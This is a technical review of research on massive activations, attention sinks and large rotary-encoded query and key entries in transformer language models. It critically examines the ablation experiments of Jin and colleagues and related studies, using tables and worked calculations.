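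The range includes zero, so removing the unusual value of coordinate 894 leaves the sink intact. Other tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in this coordinate without developing massive activations, so the first token must have other features that help trigger the activation. In this experiment, coordinate 894 works more like a switch that a strongly negative value turns off. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* suggests that the first token is special because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way on every prompt. In the seven models the paper examined, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when they came first.

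### Clamping the activations in three models

The GPT-2 scaling test shows that attention responds to a small change in the activation, but not that the sink would vanish without it. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, Li (2026) intervened more strongly by overwriting the three largest massive coordinates after every layer with either zero or their median in that layer. These coordinates are large only at a few tokens, so using the median also removes their massive size, unlike own-mean replacement.

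| Model | Attention to first token, before | After | Loss, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |

The intervention collapses the sink in Llama-3-8B but not in GPT-2 or Pythia. In Llama-3-8B, the freed attention spreads widely, while the attention that tokens pay to themselves and to the previous token hardly changes. A typical attention pattern was about as concentrated as an even split between four tokens before the intervention, and between 46 afterwards.

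The loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) rises steeply in all three models. Llama-3-8B ends up worse than if it guessed uniformly among its 128,256 vocabulary items, which would give a loss of 11.8. Overwriting three random coordinates raises the loss by at most 0.18. GPT-2 and Pythia get much worse even though their attention sinks remain, so removing a sink can't be the only way this intervention harms a model.

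Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama normalises with the root mean square alone, while GPT-2 and Pythia use an older method that also subtracts the mean. Llama also applies RoPE to whole query and key vectors, whereas Pythia applies it to only part of each vector and GPT-2 doesn't use it. But the models also differ in size and training data, and comparing Llama with only two other models cannot establish which difference matters. Li also used only eight texts and clamped only three coordinates.

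The two GPT-2 results are compatible. The scaling test changed only coordinate 447, so the change in attention measures sensitivity to that coordinate. Clamping before normalisation also shrinks the divisor, which makes the first token's other coordinates larger. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so these other coordinates may be enough to identify the first token and sustain the sink. Li did not test this explanation.

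### Changing normalisation and gating during training

Intervening on a trained model can damage functions that came to depend on the activations during training. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* avoids this problem by using models trained from scratch. Its baseline is a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and each variant changes one part of the design or training. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are across the heads.

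| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with queries and keys normalised instead of the attention input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, computed from the current token | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
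| One gate per head, with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The normalisation variants nearly eliminate the massive activations, and the sinks remain. Normalising a block's output limits how much it can add to the residual stream in one step. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can no longer push the others towards zero, and the trick in step 3 stops working. The model still makes the first token a sink by some other route. (QK normalisation does not have this effect when a model keeps the usual normalisation before attention as well. Qwen3-8B has both, and it has massive activations.)

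Gating also removes the sinks if the model computes the gate from the current token. A gate is a factor that scales a head's output, so it can reduce that output when the head has nothing useful to attend to. Without such a gate, the head's attention weights must still add up to one, and a token with a nearly constant value vector is a harmless place to put them. The sinks persist when the gate is fixed, because it cannot adapt to the current token.

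Sun and colleagues had found something similar in 2024, when they trained a GPT-2 with one additional learned key and value vector in each head. Most attention went to these extra vectors, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss in performance. Owen and colleagues, however, found that this method does not work for some architectures.

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence against inferring an activation's function from its size. The model in that row learned only from predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of preceding text. Its largest activation is ten times the baseline's, but its sink ratio is less than a third of the baseline's. None of these experiments tested whether the models could find information in a long prompt, so the stable perplexities do not show that context use was unaffected.

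Shi and colleagues measured task performance after weakening the sink in Qwen3-4B. From layer 7 onward, they blanked the coordinates of the first token's attention input that have the largest normalisation gains. Blanking a tenth of these coordinates raised the average score on five multiple-choice tests slightly, from 64.4% to 64.9%, but blanking all of them lowered it to 37.9%. The score on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, fell from 37.3% to 20.9%, which is close to guessing. A separately fine-tuned copy of the model kept its score of about 20% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written answer. Both mathematics tests supply their quantities in the prompt, so the distinction between contextual and parametric knowledge does not explain why only the MathQA score fell. The answer format or the different fine-tuning may explain it.

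### What carries over to queries and keys

A head computes its queries and keys from the normalised residual stream, so the size of a massive activation does not carry over to them. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, no entry can exceed 64 after normalisation, before the gains are applied. If a token's massive activations doubled from 2,500 to 5,000, its key would hardly change.

$W_K$ mixes all the residual coordinates, so a massive activation does not become one large key coordinate. In GPT-2, the contribution of coordinate 447 spreads over all 64 coordinates of a head's keys. A massive activation also affects only a few tokens, whereas a massive value in Q or K is large when measured over the whole prompt. Sink tokens whose keys have small norm, as in GPT-2, add particularly little to that measurement. The fact that massive activations are constant, and act as a fixed bias in the residual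 stream, is therefore not evidence that massive values are constant. The query and key entries could still carry information from the prompt.

The distinction between zero and own-mean replacement also applies to queries and keys, but it works differently for each. Without rotation, a coordinate that is the same in all keys has no effect on the attention weights, so replacing it with its mean in every key gives exactly the same weights as replacing it with zero. For a key entry in a pair that hardly rotates, own-mean replacement is therefore no less disruptive than zeroing, and damage from either one shows that the differences between tokens matter.

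Replacing a query entry with zero has a different effect from replacing it with its own mean $\mu_q$. Zero removes the coordinate's influence on the attention weights. With the mean, coordinate $d$ still changes the score of token $j$ relative to token $l$ by an amount proportional to $\mu_q(k_{j,d} - k_{l,d})$, so it still raises the scores of certain keys, but this effect no longer varies from one query to the next. A large query entry could therefore be constant and still be necessary for finding content in the prompt, because the keys supply the content. If replacing the entry with its mean did no harm, its size would be a poor candidate for an indicator of context use, even if zeroing it destroyed retrieval.

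RoPE turns a fast pair's arrow through every direction as the position changes, so the arrow's average over a long prompt is close to zero even if it is long and constant before rotation. Own-mean replacement with averages taken after RoPE would therefore amount to zeroing these entries. To keep their typical size, an experimenter has to average and replace them before the rotation.

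## Why models with rotary position encoding develop large query and key entries

A head computes its queries and keys with learned matrices. RoPE then rotates each pair of coordinates by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Training adjusts the matrices with this rotation in place, so a pair tends to develop large entries if they are useful at its rate of rotation.

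### The contribution of one pair

Suppose a pair's query arrow has length $a$ and starts at angle $\alpha$, and its key arrow has length $b$ and starts at angle $\beta$. RoPE turns them to $\alpha + m\theta$ and $\beta + n\theta$, so the pair adds

$$ab\cos\big((\alpha - \beta) + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

to the score, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The tokens determine $a$, $b$ and the starting angle $\alpha - \beta$. Distance only adds $(m-n)\theta$ to that angle.

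In a head with 128 coordinates, the slowest pair turns by $10000^{-126/128}$, or about 0.000115 radians per token. Over 4,096 tokens, the context length of Llama-2-7B, it turns 0.47 radians, or about 27 degrees. At that distance, arrows that started aligned still contribute 89% of $ab$, or −89% if they started opposed. The contribution is less stable when the arrows start at right angles, because it moves from zero to either 46% or −46% of $ab$. A slow pair therefore preserves a signal best when its arrows start well away from a right angle.

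The fastest pair completes 652 circles over the same 4,096 tokens. Its contribution averages close to zero over all distances, with a variance of about $(ab)^2/2$. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for any group of sufficiently fast pairs, whatever lengths and angles the model has learned. If a head has to prefer a relevant word to an irrelevant one, a large fast pair can reverse the preference when only the distance changes. They call this semantic reversal. Slow pairs, in contrast, are no use for telling neighbouring positions apart, because a shift of one token hardly changes their contribution.

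Training may therefore enlarge the slowly rotating pairs of query and key entries in heads that select tokens by content, and the quickly rotating pairs in heads that select tokens by position.

### Large slow pairs and positional heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues found this division in Gemma 7B, where each head has 256 coordinates, or 128 pairs. They ran ten Shakespeare quotations through the model and averaged the length of each pair's arrows over the heads in each layer. The slowest pairs had by far the longest arrows in every layer, while fast pairs stood out mainly in the first and last layers. Within single heads, the length was concentrated in narrow bands of slow pairs. For the queries, the pattern stayed almost the same when the text was Italian, Chinese, Python code or sums of large integers, which suggests that the model's weights largely determine which pairs are large.

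The two first-layer heads with large fast pairs are positional. In one, each token attends to itself, and in the other, each token attends to the one before it. A head can make tokens attend to themselves by giving all tokens nearly the same vector $\psi$ as both query and key. The contribution is $\|\psi\|^2\cos((m-n)\theta)$, which is largest at distance zero and drops most quickly with distance in the fastest pairs. To attend to the previous token, the head needs keys that are one rotation step ahead of the queries.

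Gemma 7B comes close to this construction. One token in the self-attending head scored 383 with itself and 82 with the previous token. Its score with itself would have been 484 if its query and key had pointed in exactly the same direction. Barbero and colleagues also prove that a single head without position encoding cannot produce such a pattern. If a text begins with the same token twice after the start marker, both copies have the same key, so neither can receive more than half of the attention.

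### Rotary offset features

Jonasson gives a more specific account of the slow bands. For each pair of coordinates, he averages the query and key vectors over the text and calculates the contribution of the two averages at each distance. He calls the pair a rotary offset feature if this contribution stays below its starting value at every later distance up to the context length $L$.

Suppose the two arrows start at an angle $s$ apart and the rotation first widens the angle. The contribution falls until the arrows point in opposite directions, then rises again, and returns to its starting value after a total turn of $2\pi - 2s$. To stay below that value throughout the context, the pair needs

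$$L\theta < 2\pi - 2s.$$

Since $s$ cannot be negative, $\theta$ must be smaller than $2\pi/L$, which means that the pair must not complete a circle within the context. For a given speed, the starting angle must also satisfy $s < \pi - L\theta/2$. (Jonasson measures the angle the other way round the circle, so he states this second condition as a lower bound, $\varphi > \pi + L\theta/2$.)

In a 128-coordinate head with a context of 4,096 tokens, pairs 46 to 63 meet the frequency condition. In Phi-1, with 16 rotating pairs and a context of 2,048 tokens, pairs 11 to 15 meet it. Pair 10 turns slightly more than a full circle, which fits the jump in length between pairs 10 and 11. *CoPE* (2026), a paper on long texts, uses a similar cutoff for a different reason. The slower pairs never complete a circle during training, so they can behave unpredictably on longer texts.

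Jonasson tested both conditions on the keys of three models. He counted a pair as an outlier if its average key arrow was longer than 6.

| Model | Pairs that meet the frequency condition | Outliers | Outliers that meet the frequency condition | Outliers that also meet the angle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 of 12,288 | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 1,242 of 65,536 | 95% | 72% |
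| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 of 13,824 | 92% | 66% |

(In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 16 query heads share each rotated key and the table counts the key 16 times, so there are really 40 outliers among 864 pairs.)

If the outliers were scattered at random, the frequency condition would cover about 30% of them and both conditions together about 10%. With a stricter cutoff of 12, the frequency condition covers every outlier in all three models. However, only around 6% of the roughly 18,400 pairs that meet the frequency condition in Llama-2-7B are outliers. The rule predicts the frequencies at which large entries can form but not which heads will have them.

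The bands that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B also fit the rule. They start at about 0.0006 radians per token, so a full circle takes about 10,000 tokens, which is longer than the model's context of about 8,000. Llama 3.1 8B may not fit. Its bands start near pair 40 of 64, which by the standard formula completes a circle in about 23,000 tokens, far fewer than the model's context of 128,000. This would break the rule unless the bands formed while the model was training on shorter texts.

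In the Phi-1 head that Jonasson examined most closely, pair 12 contributes about −35 to the attention score at distance zero. Up to a distance of about 50 tokens, leaving it out raises all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the softmax gives almost the same weights. Further away, the other pairs sometimes line up again, and without pair 12 to keep the scores low, the head would attend to distant tokens at certain intervals.

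Even so, the offset is only roughly constant. If the arrows of pair 12 started exactly at the limit, 121 degrees apart, the contribution would fall from −35 to about −67 at a distance of 1,000 tokens. After division by $\sqrt{64}$, this would lower the score by 4 and cut the token's attention weight by a factor of more than 50.

### Offset or content

Because slow pairs contain little information about position, Jin and colleagues conclude instead that the large entries mainly encode semantic content. An offset, by contrast, lowers the scores of ordinary tokens whatever they mean. This difference matters for an indicator of context use, because entries that encode content could differ between an answer from the prompt and an answer from memory, whereas a fixed offset would be the same for both.

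Barbero and colleagues also suspect that the slow bands carry semantic information, but the one band they analyse in detail looks much more like an offset. It belongs to a Gemma 7B head in which a token that follows an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and every other token attends to the marker at the start of the text. The band is a single slow pair, number 118 of 128 counting from zero. These are its approximate arrows:

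| | Arrow | Dot product with an ordinary query |
|---|---|---|
| Query of an ordinary token | (−4.1, 11.3) | |
| Key of an ordinary token | (11.2, −3.5) | −85.5 |
| Key of the start marker | (−2.5, 1.3) | +24.9 |

After the division by $\sqrt{256}$, this pair adds 6.9 more to the start marker's score than to any ordinary token's. If the other pairs contributed equally to both scores, the marker would receive about 1,000 times as much attention. The band separates the marker from ordinary tokens but hardly distinguishes among them. The fast pairs pick out an apostrophe in the previous position.

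These figures also satisfy Jonasson's definition. The ordinary query and key start 127 degrees apart, and the rotation first widens the angle. The pair turns by 96 degrees over 8,192 tokens, so the limit for the starting angle is 132 degrees. So the band that Barbero and colleagues offer as an example of a semantic channel is a rotary offset feature that maintains an attention sink. The sink in Jonasson's Phi-1 head works similarly.

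According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), queries and keys must stay separated, because positive dot products between ordinary tokens would otherwise overwhelm the sink token. *TriAttention* (2026) approximates queries and keys that lie close to fixed centres by those centres, so the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens and not on their content.

One weakness in the case for the offset is that Jonasson selects outliers by the length of their average vector, so he may miss pairs that encode content by pointing in different directions for different words.

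A pair can also carry content while supplying an offset. In the Gemma band, the query arrow has a length of 12. If one key extends 1 unit further than another in the direction of that arrow, its score is 12/16, or 0.75, higher, and it gets about twice the attention weight. These small differences could depend on the words in the prompt. Testing this would require measuring how much the ordinary keys vary within the band and whether that variation predicts which tokens the head selects.

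Barbero and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows which part of the offset a model needs. They trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch on Wikipedia texts of 8,192 tokens. One rotated every pair, another left the slowest quarter unrotated, and a third rotated none. At this length, the slowest 22% of pairs meet Jonasson's frequency condition, so the second version could not form a rotary offset feature. Its perplexity was still 4.44, compared with 4.46 for full RoPE and 4.86 without rotation.

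The difference between 4.44 and 4.46 is small, and perplexity is a weak measure of retrieval from long prompts. But the result suggests that a model does not need the slow pairs to weaken with distance if it is trained without that effect. Both a fixed preference for a sink token and a content signal would remain in the unrotated pairs.

Even a fixed offset could be necessary for the model to use the prompt. If a head loses the offset, its attention can leave the sink or move to distant tokens, which could ruin retrieval. However, the detailed evidence for the offset interpretation comes from only two heads, one in Phi-1 and one in Gemma 7B.

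### Does RoPE cause the pattern?

Jin and colleagues argue that RoPE causes the concentration of massive values, meaning the alignment of large entries at similar coordinates across heads. This claim is narrower than saying that RoPE causes large entries, which also occur in models without RoPE. Jin and colleagues overwrote large entries in two such models, OPT and Jamba, but did not find them aligned across heads. They give four arguments that RoPE causes the alignment.

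Jin and colleagues argue that the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions carry the least positional information, so entries that encode meaning should collect there. This explains where the entries would be in a model with RoPE, but it doesn't show that a model without RoPE would lack the pattern. Jin and colleagues also point out that overwriting the entries harms the model's performance. This shows that the model needs the entries, but not that they encode meaning, because losing an offset could cause the same harm.

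Another argument for RoPE as the cause is that it rotates queries and keys but not value vectors, and the large entries appear in queries and keys but not in value vectors. But the head also uses these vectors differently. It passes the dot products of queries and keys through a softmax, whereas it only takes a weighted sum of the value vectors. That difference alone could produce large entries in Q and K.

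Phi-1 allows a better comparison because it rotates only half of each query and key. The rotated and unrotated coordinates come from the same input and enter the same dot product. Jonasson's map of the largest entries shows the two bands in the rotated half and no comparable bands in the unrotated half. This is stronger evidence that RoPE causes the pattern than the pattern's absence in V, although it comes from one small model.

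The mirrored clusters, one in each half of the vector, are also hard to explain without rotation. Most software stores the two coordinates of each RoPE pair half a vector apart, so coordinate 50 of a 128-coordinate head is paired with coordinate 114, a link that models without RoPE don't have.

Jin and colleagues check this only by visual inspection, and the two members of a pair need not be equally large. In the Gemma band above, the query's second coordinate is almost three times as large as its first, while the key's first coordinate is more than three times as large as its second. A stricter test would match each large coordinate with its exact partner and compare the results with those for randomly chosen partners.

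The remaining evidence is that Jin and colleagues found the pattern in every RoPE model they examined, including Falcon3, GPT-NeoX and the image-and-text model Qwen2-VL, and in none of the four families without RoPE (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba). But the two groups also differ in other ways. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT are older designs with learned position vectors. Jamba is newer, but it has only one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, which process the text in order and could supply positional information.

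To isolate RoPE, Jin and colleagues point to GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which they describe as sharing an architecture except for RoPE. The documentation of GPT-NeoX gives reason to doubt this. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes a network with 20 billion parameters that follows GPT-3 with several notable changes, and RoPE is only one of them. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of architectures, also lists these:

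- attention and feed-forward layers that run in parallel
- a different initialisation of the weights
- dense attention in every layer, where GPT-3 alternates dense and sparse layers.

*Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), a survey, adds that GPT-NeoX's tokenizer differs from GPT-2's in its training data and its treatment of spaces. These sources compare GPT-NeoX with GPT-3 and GPT-2, so they do not establish every way it differs from GPT-Neo. The comparison isolates RoPE only if GPT-Neo matches GPT-NeoX on each of these points and in size, which Jin and colleagues do not show.

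GPT-NeoX rotates only the first quarter of each query and key, so it would allow the same test within a head as Phi-1 does. If rotation shapes the pattern, the aligned large entries should be in that quarter. Jin and colleagues report that the model has the pattern, but not whether it is confined to the rotated coordinates.

Existing models would allow a cleaner comparison. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a study of how models store facts, replaced the learned position vectors of a small GPT-2 with RoPE and kept its 12 layers and 12 heads. Training the original design on the same data would give a pair that differs only in position encoding. Barbero and colleagues have already trained such a pair of Gemma 2B models, one with full RoPE and one with no rotation. They published the models' perplexities but not the lengths of their queries and keys. Those measurements would have shown directly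 whether the slow bands disappear without RoPE.

### Learned weights rather than the rotation itself

Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values form gradually during training and are not solely an effect of adding RoPE, because their maps match before and after RoPE is applied and the rotation has no trainable parameters.

Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of query and key coordinates, which preserves each pair's length. Rotation can therefore increase the larger entry in a pair by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which happens when both entries start with equal magnitude. If a coordinate is many times larger than the rest after rotation, its pair must have been large already. The large entries therefore come from the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the residual-stream vectors they multiply, and any bias terms the model adds.

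The match between the maps adds little to this argument, because slow pairs hardly turn in a short prompt, whatever produced their large entries.

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* examines why heads that attend to a fixed distance have nearly rank-one queries and keys. The residual-stream vectors and the weight matrices are both much more varied than the queries and keys they produce, so the near-rank-one structure must arise from how the two interact. In these heads, the dimension pairs that rotate at fast and medium speeds matter more than the slow ones, so a nearly constant query or key vector does not always serve to add a slowly varying offset to the attention scores.

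RoPE can thus cause the pattern only indirectly, through its effect on training. Training computes the loss with the rotation applied, so the rotation affects each update to $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Large entries in the slowly rotating pairs can become useful under these conditions, and the trained weights then produce them. Comparing otherwise identical models with and without RoPE at successive stages of training would show when the bands form and whether they depend on the rotation.

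## Overwriting the large query and key entries in three models

Jin and colleagues tested what the large entries do by overwriting them while a model processed its prompt, then letting the model answer. They used Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three instruction-tuned models from 2024. The results are the main evidence for their argument.

### The intervention and the tasks

Write $X_{i,j,k}$ for the query entry at token $i$, head $j$ and coordinate $k$ in one layer. For every token and every head, the intervention replaces the largest entry:

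$$X_{i,j,k} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{Mean}(X) & \text{if } k = \arg\max_{k'} X_{i,j,k'} \\ X_{i,j,k} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$\text{Mean}(X)$ is the average of the whole query tensor over all tokens, heads and coordinates. If that average is zero, a query of (1, 2, −1, 10) becomes (1, 2, −1, 0). Jin and colleagues treat the keys the same way. In a head with 128 coordinates, they change less than 1% of the entries.

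They overwrite entries only during prefilling, so the tokens of the answer compute normal queries and keys but read from altered ones. Jin and colleagues explain that overwriting entries in both phases would damage the model's basic ability to produce language, whereas the restriction lets them attribute any change to the processing of context. Their explanation also suggests that the entries do more than serve contextual knowledge. (The two roles are hard to separate, because a model also reads its prompt while it writes.)

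As a control, they overwrite the smallest entry of each head instead of the largest, using $\arg\min$ in the same formula.

| Task | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | solve a school mathematics problem and write the number | about 0% |
| AQUA | solve an algebra problem with five options | 20% |
| Passkey | repeat 6, 12 or 48 digits placed in filler text | about 0% |
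| IMDB | label a film review positive or negative | 50% |
| Cities | judge a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" | 50% |
| Sports, Art, Technology, Celebrity | answer a yes/no question about a fact | 50% |

Jin and colleagues classify the first four tasks as contextual and the others as parametric. They used 1,496 Cities statements, 1,000 film reviews and 200 questions for each of the four subjects in the last row. A language model wrote those questions, and a second model and human reviewers checked them. The guessing scores of 50% are based on the assumption that both answers are equally common. The answer is yes for six of the twelve subject questions printed in the paper and no for the other six.

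The GSM8K problems are the first 1,000 in that dataset's public training set. A model may have been trained on some of them, in which case part of its normal score comes from memorization.

### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the intervention.

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
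| Passkey, 6 digits | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey, 12 digits | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
| Passkey, 48 digits | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| IMDB | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 81.0 → 72.0 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
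| Celebrity | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

The control barely affects any of these scores. Its largest effect is an increase of 2.7 points on IMDB in Gemma2-9B.

A further task asks the model to combine two inequalities. Given A > B and B > C, for example, it has to choose the relation between A and C from three options. The intervention reduced accuracy from 77% to 3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 12% in Mistral-7B. (The paper prints these scores as 0.77%, 0.03% and so on, which must be fractions.)

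Perplexity rises as well:

| Model | AQUA | GSM8K | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 4.8 → 13.9 | 6.1 → 16.8 | 14.4 → 48.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 → 10.3 | 4.2 → 8.4 | 8.4 → 112.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 9.5 | 2.0 → 8.6 | 8.5 → 14.7 |

The control changes none of these figures by more than 1.8. But all three datasets are contextual, so we cannot tell from the perplexities whether the damage is smaller for factual questions. Jin and colleagues also print a perplexity beside each of their sample answers, which suggests they measured it on the text the model had generated. If so, the figures before and after the intervention were measured on different texts. Jin and colleagues also point out that a model that repeats one phrase endlessly can have a perplexity as low as 2.99.

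They measure diversity as the share of two-word sequences in the output that are distinct. In Llama3-8B, diversity falls on all three datasets. In Gemma2-9B, it falls from 0.81 to 0.09 on IMDB but rises from 0.65 to 0.72 on GSM8K. The drop on IMDB could mean that Gemma2-9B gave nearly the same reply to many reviews.

### The case for a contextual role

Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are critical for understanding contextual knowledge but have only a limited influence on recall. On their project page, they add that the control, which did no harm, shows how specific this role is. In a summary for general readers, they contrast interpreting the current input with retrieving what the model has stored.

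The results are good evidence for this conclusion. After the intervention, Llama3-8B almost always fails to repeat a six-digit number from a prompt of fewer than 128 tokens, but it still judges 88% of the statements about cities correctly, so it must still be able to read a short statement, recall where the city is and give a usable answer. Three models from different developers show the same contrast, and different replacement constants give similar results. In a separate test with false statements in the prompt, disrupted models also relied on the prompt less than intact ones.

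Overwriting the large query and key entries harms contextual tasks more than factual ones, but general damage to attention could produce the same contrast. There is no matching intervention that ruins recall while leaving the use of context intact.

### Factual accuracy after allowing for guessing

An accuracy of 75% looks like a moderate loss, but on a yes/no question it is only halfway between guessing and perfection. The chance-corrected loss allows for this by measuring the share of above-chance accuracy that an intervention removes:

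$$\text{loss} = \frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0 - c},$$

where $a_0$ is the accuracy before the intervention, $a_1$ the accuracy after it and $c$ the score from guessing. On the Art questions, Llama3-8B falls from 93.5% to 64.0%. It was 43.5 points above chance and loses 29.5 of them, so its chance-corrected loss is 68%.

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 47% | 23% | 34% |
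| Sports | 43% | 46% | 47% |
| Art | 47% | 68% | 58% |
| Technology | 29% | 41% | 48% |
| Celebrity | 25% | 49% | 52% |

The median of these fifteen losses is 47% of above-chance accuracy, a substantial part of what the models could do on these tasks. Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the damage to Cities as a degradation of only 15–20%. On GSM8K, where guessing scores close to zero, the losses are 81% for Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B and 95% for Llama3-8B. The losses are still larger on the contextual tasks, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw scores.

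The corrected figures are uncertain. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 64% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the corrected loss for Llama3-8B on Art could be from roughly 52% to 83%. The loss also depends on the balance of answers. If 60% of the Art questions had the same answer, a model that always gave it would score 60%, and the loss would be 88%.

The formula could also err in the other direction, by underestimating how much knowledge the disrupted model kept. A reply that is neither yes nor no presumably counts as wrong, so if the model gave such replies to some Art questions, part of its drop in accuracy would come from failing to answer rather than from lost knowledge.

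In a small replication on a fourth model, Llama-2-7B, *Massive Activations in DroPE* (Africa, 2026) found heavier damage to recall. Replacing the top coordinate of each head reduced accuracy on Cities from 89.5% to 57.5%, a loss of 81% of the accuracy above chance.

### Replies that ignore the question

On IMDB, accuracy falls far below the roughly 50% that a model would get by guessing "positive" or "negative" for every review. To score only 1.8% by guessing, Gemma2-9B would have to give a label in fewer than 4% of its replies. The corresponding shares are 13% for Qwen2.5-7B and 22% for Llama3-8B. A model could also score this badly by reversing the labels, but the sample replies show a different problem.

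In one example, Gemma2-9B congratulates the user on planning to make a film and offers to help with ideas. Llama3-8B restates its instructions in the first person, describing itself as a helpful film critic. Qwen2.5-7B proposes a scene in which Lena, the main character, discusses Ingmar Bergman's work at a film festival in Stockholm.

The last reply is evidence that the model still used its context. One review that Jin and colleagues reproduce describes a film about a Swedish student named Lena and mentions Stockholm and Bergman. If this was the review in the prompt, the disrupted model took at least three details from it and used them coherently. The model did not do the requested task, but a score of zero for this reply does not mean that the prompt's content failed to reach the model.

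Another sample, attributed to Llama, is a long passage from a film review followed by the instruction to judge it. Either the model copied its prompt, which would require detailed access to the text, or the software recorded part of the prompt as output. In both cases, the missing label does not show how well the model understood the review.

The same problem affects other contextual tasks. After the intervention, all three models score below chance (20%) on AQUA. Qwen2.5-7B scores 3% on the inequalities, where chance is 33% because there are three options. Jin and colleagues remark that a model may not respond at all to even the shortest passkey task once they remove its massive values. A low score can therefore mean that the model could not find the information, could not use it, or did not attempt the task.

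The instruction is part of the prompt, so a model that ignores it has failed to use its context. This is consistent with the general claim that the large entries help a model use its prompt. But the Cities prompts also start with an instruction, "Judge the statement is True or False", and Llama3-8B must have followed it in at least 88% of cases to score as it did. A better measure would count valid replies separately from correct ones. For IMDB, it could compare the probabilities that the model gives to "positive" and "negative", regardless of what text it would generate.

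### How much the model has to read and write

The tasks also differ in length. A Cities prompt contains two short sentences and needs a one-word answer. A film review can be several hundred words long. Passkey prompts have up to 1,024 tokens, and a GSM8K problem typically takes two to eight steps of written reasoning.

Prompt length cannot explain the whole contrast, because the six-digit passkey already fails in fewer than 128 tokens and the inequalities are shorter still. The number of items that a model has to retrieve correctly may matter more. Suppose the intervention makes each retrieval from the prompt succeed with probability 0.67, independently of the others, and that a model that misses something in a yes/no question guesses. The scores would then be:

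| Task | Retrievals needed | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question that depends on two words | 2 | 72% |
| Six-digit passkey | 6 | 9% |
| Mathematics problem with eight relevant items | 8 | 4% |
| Twelve-digit passkey | 12 | 0.8% |

For the yes/no question, the model retrieves both words in 45% of cases and guesses correctly in half of the other 55%. These numbers are close to several of the results for Llama3-8B, even though the calculation applies the same damage to every retrieval and does not distinguish contextual from parametric knowledge. The model is much too simple to describe what happens inside a transformer. For instance, some tokenizers combine several digits into one token, and errors are unlikely to be independent. But it does show that general damage to attention could produce a contrast of this size.

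Restricting the overwriting to prefilling puts long answers at a further disadvantage. The prompt's keys lose their large entries, but the keys of newly generated tokens keep theirs. In the four-coordinate example in the opening section, the large coordinate added 90 to every dot product, which left the attention weights unchanged. If only the answer's keys kept this contribution, an answer token with an intact query would give nearly all its attention to other answer tokens. A negative contribution would instead draw attention away from the answer.

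This imbalance does not exist when the model computes the first token of its answer, because all keys then come from the prompt. It can affect only later tokens, so it can influence a written solution to a mathematics problem but not an immediate "yes" or "no". Part of the gap between GSM8K and Cities may come from this mismatch between altered and unaltered keys. Jin and colleagues introduced the restriction to protect the model's ability to generate text, but it could have harmed long answers.

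Tasks with the same format would remove most of these differences. An experimenter could state in the prompt that an invented city is in Peru, then ask the model to judge a statement about its location. The answer would be "true" or "false", as it would be for a question about Tokyo, and adding an unrelated sentence to the Tokyo prompt could make the two equally long. If accuracy fell to 50% for invented cities and stayed near 88% for real ones, that would be much clearer evidence that the damage was specific to using context. The experimenter could also ask for facts in free text, such as a list of six capitals, so that recall requires as many correct items as a passkey.

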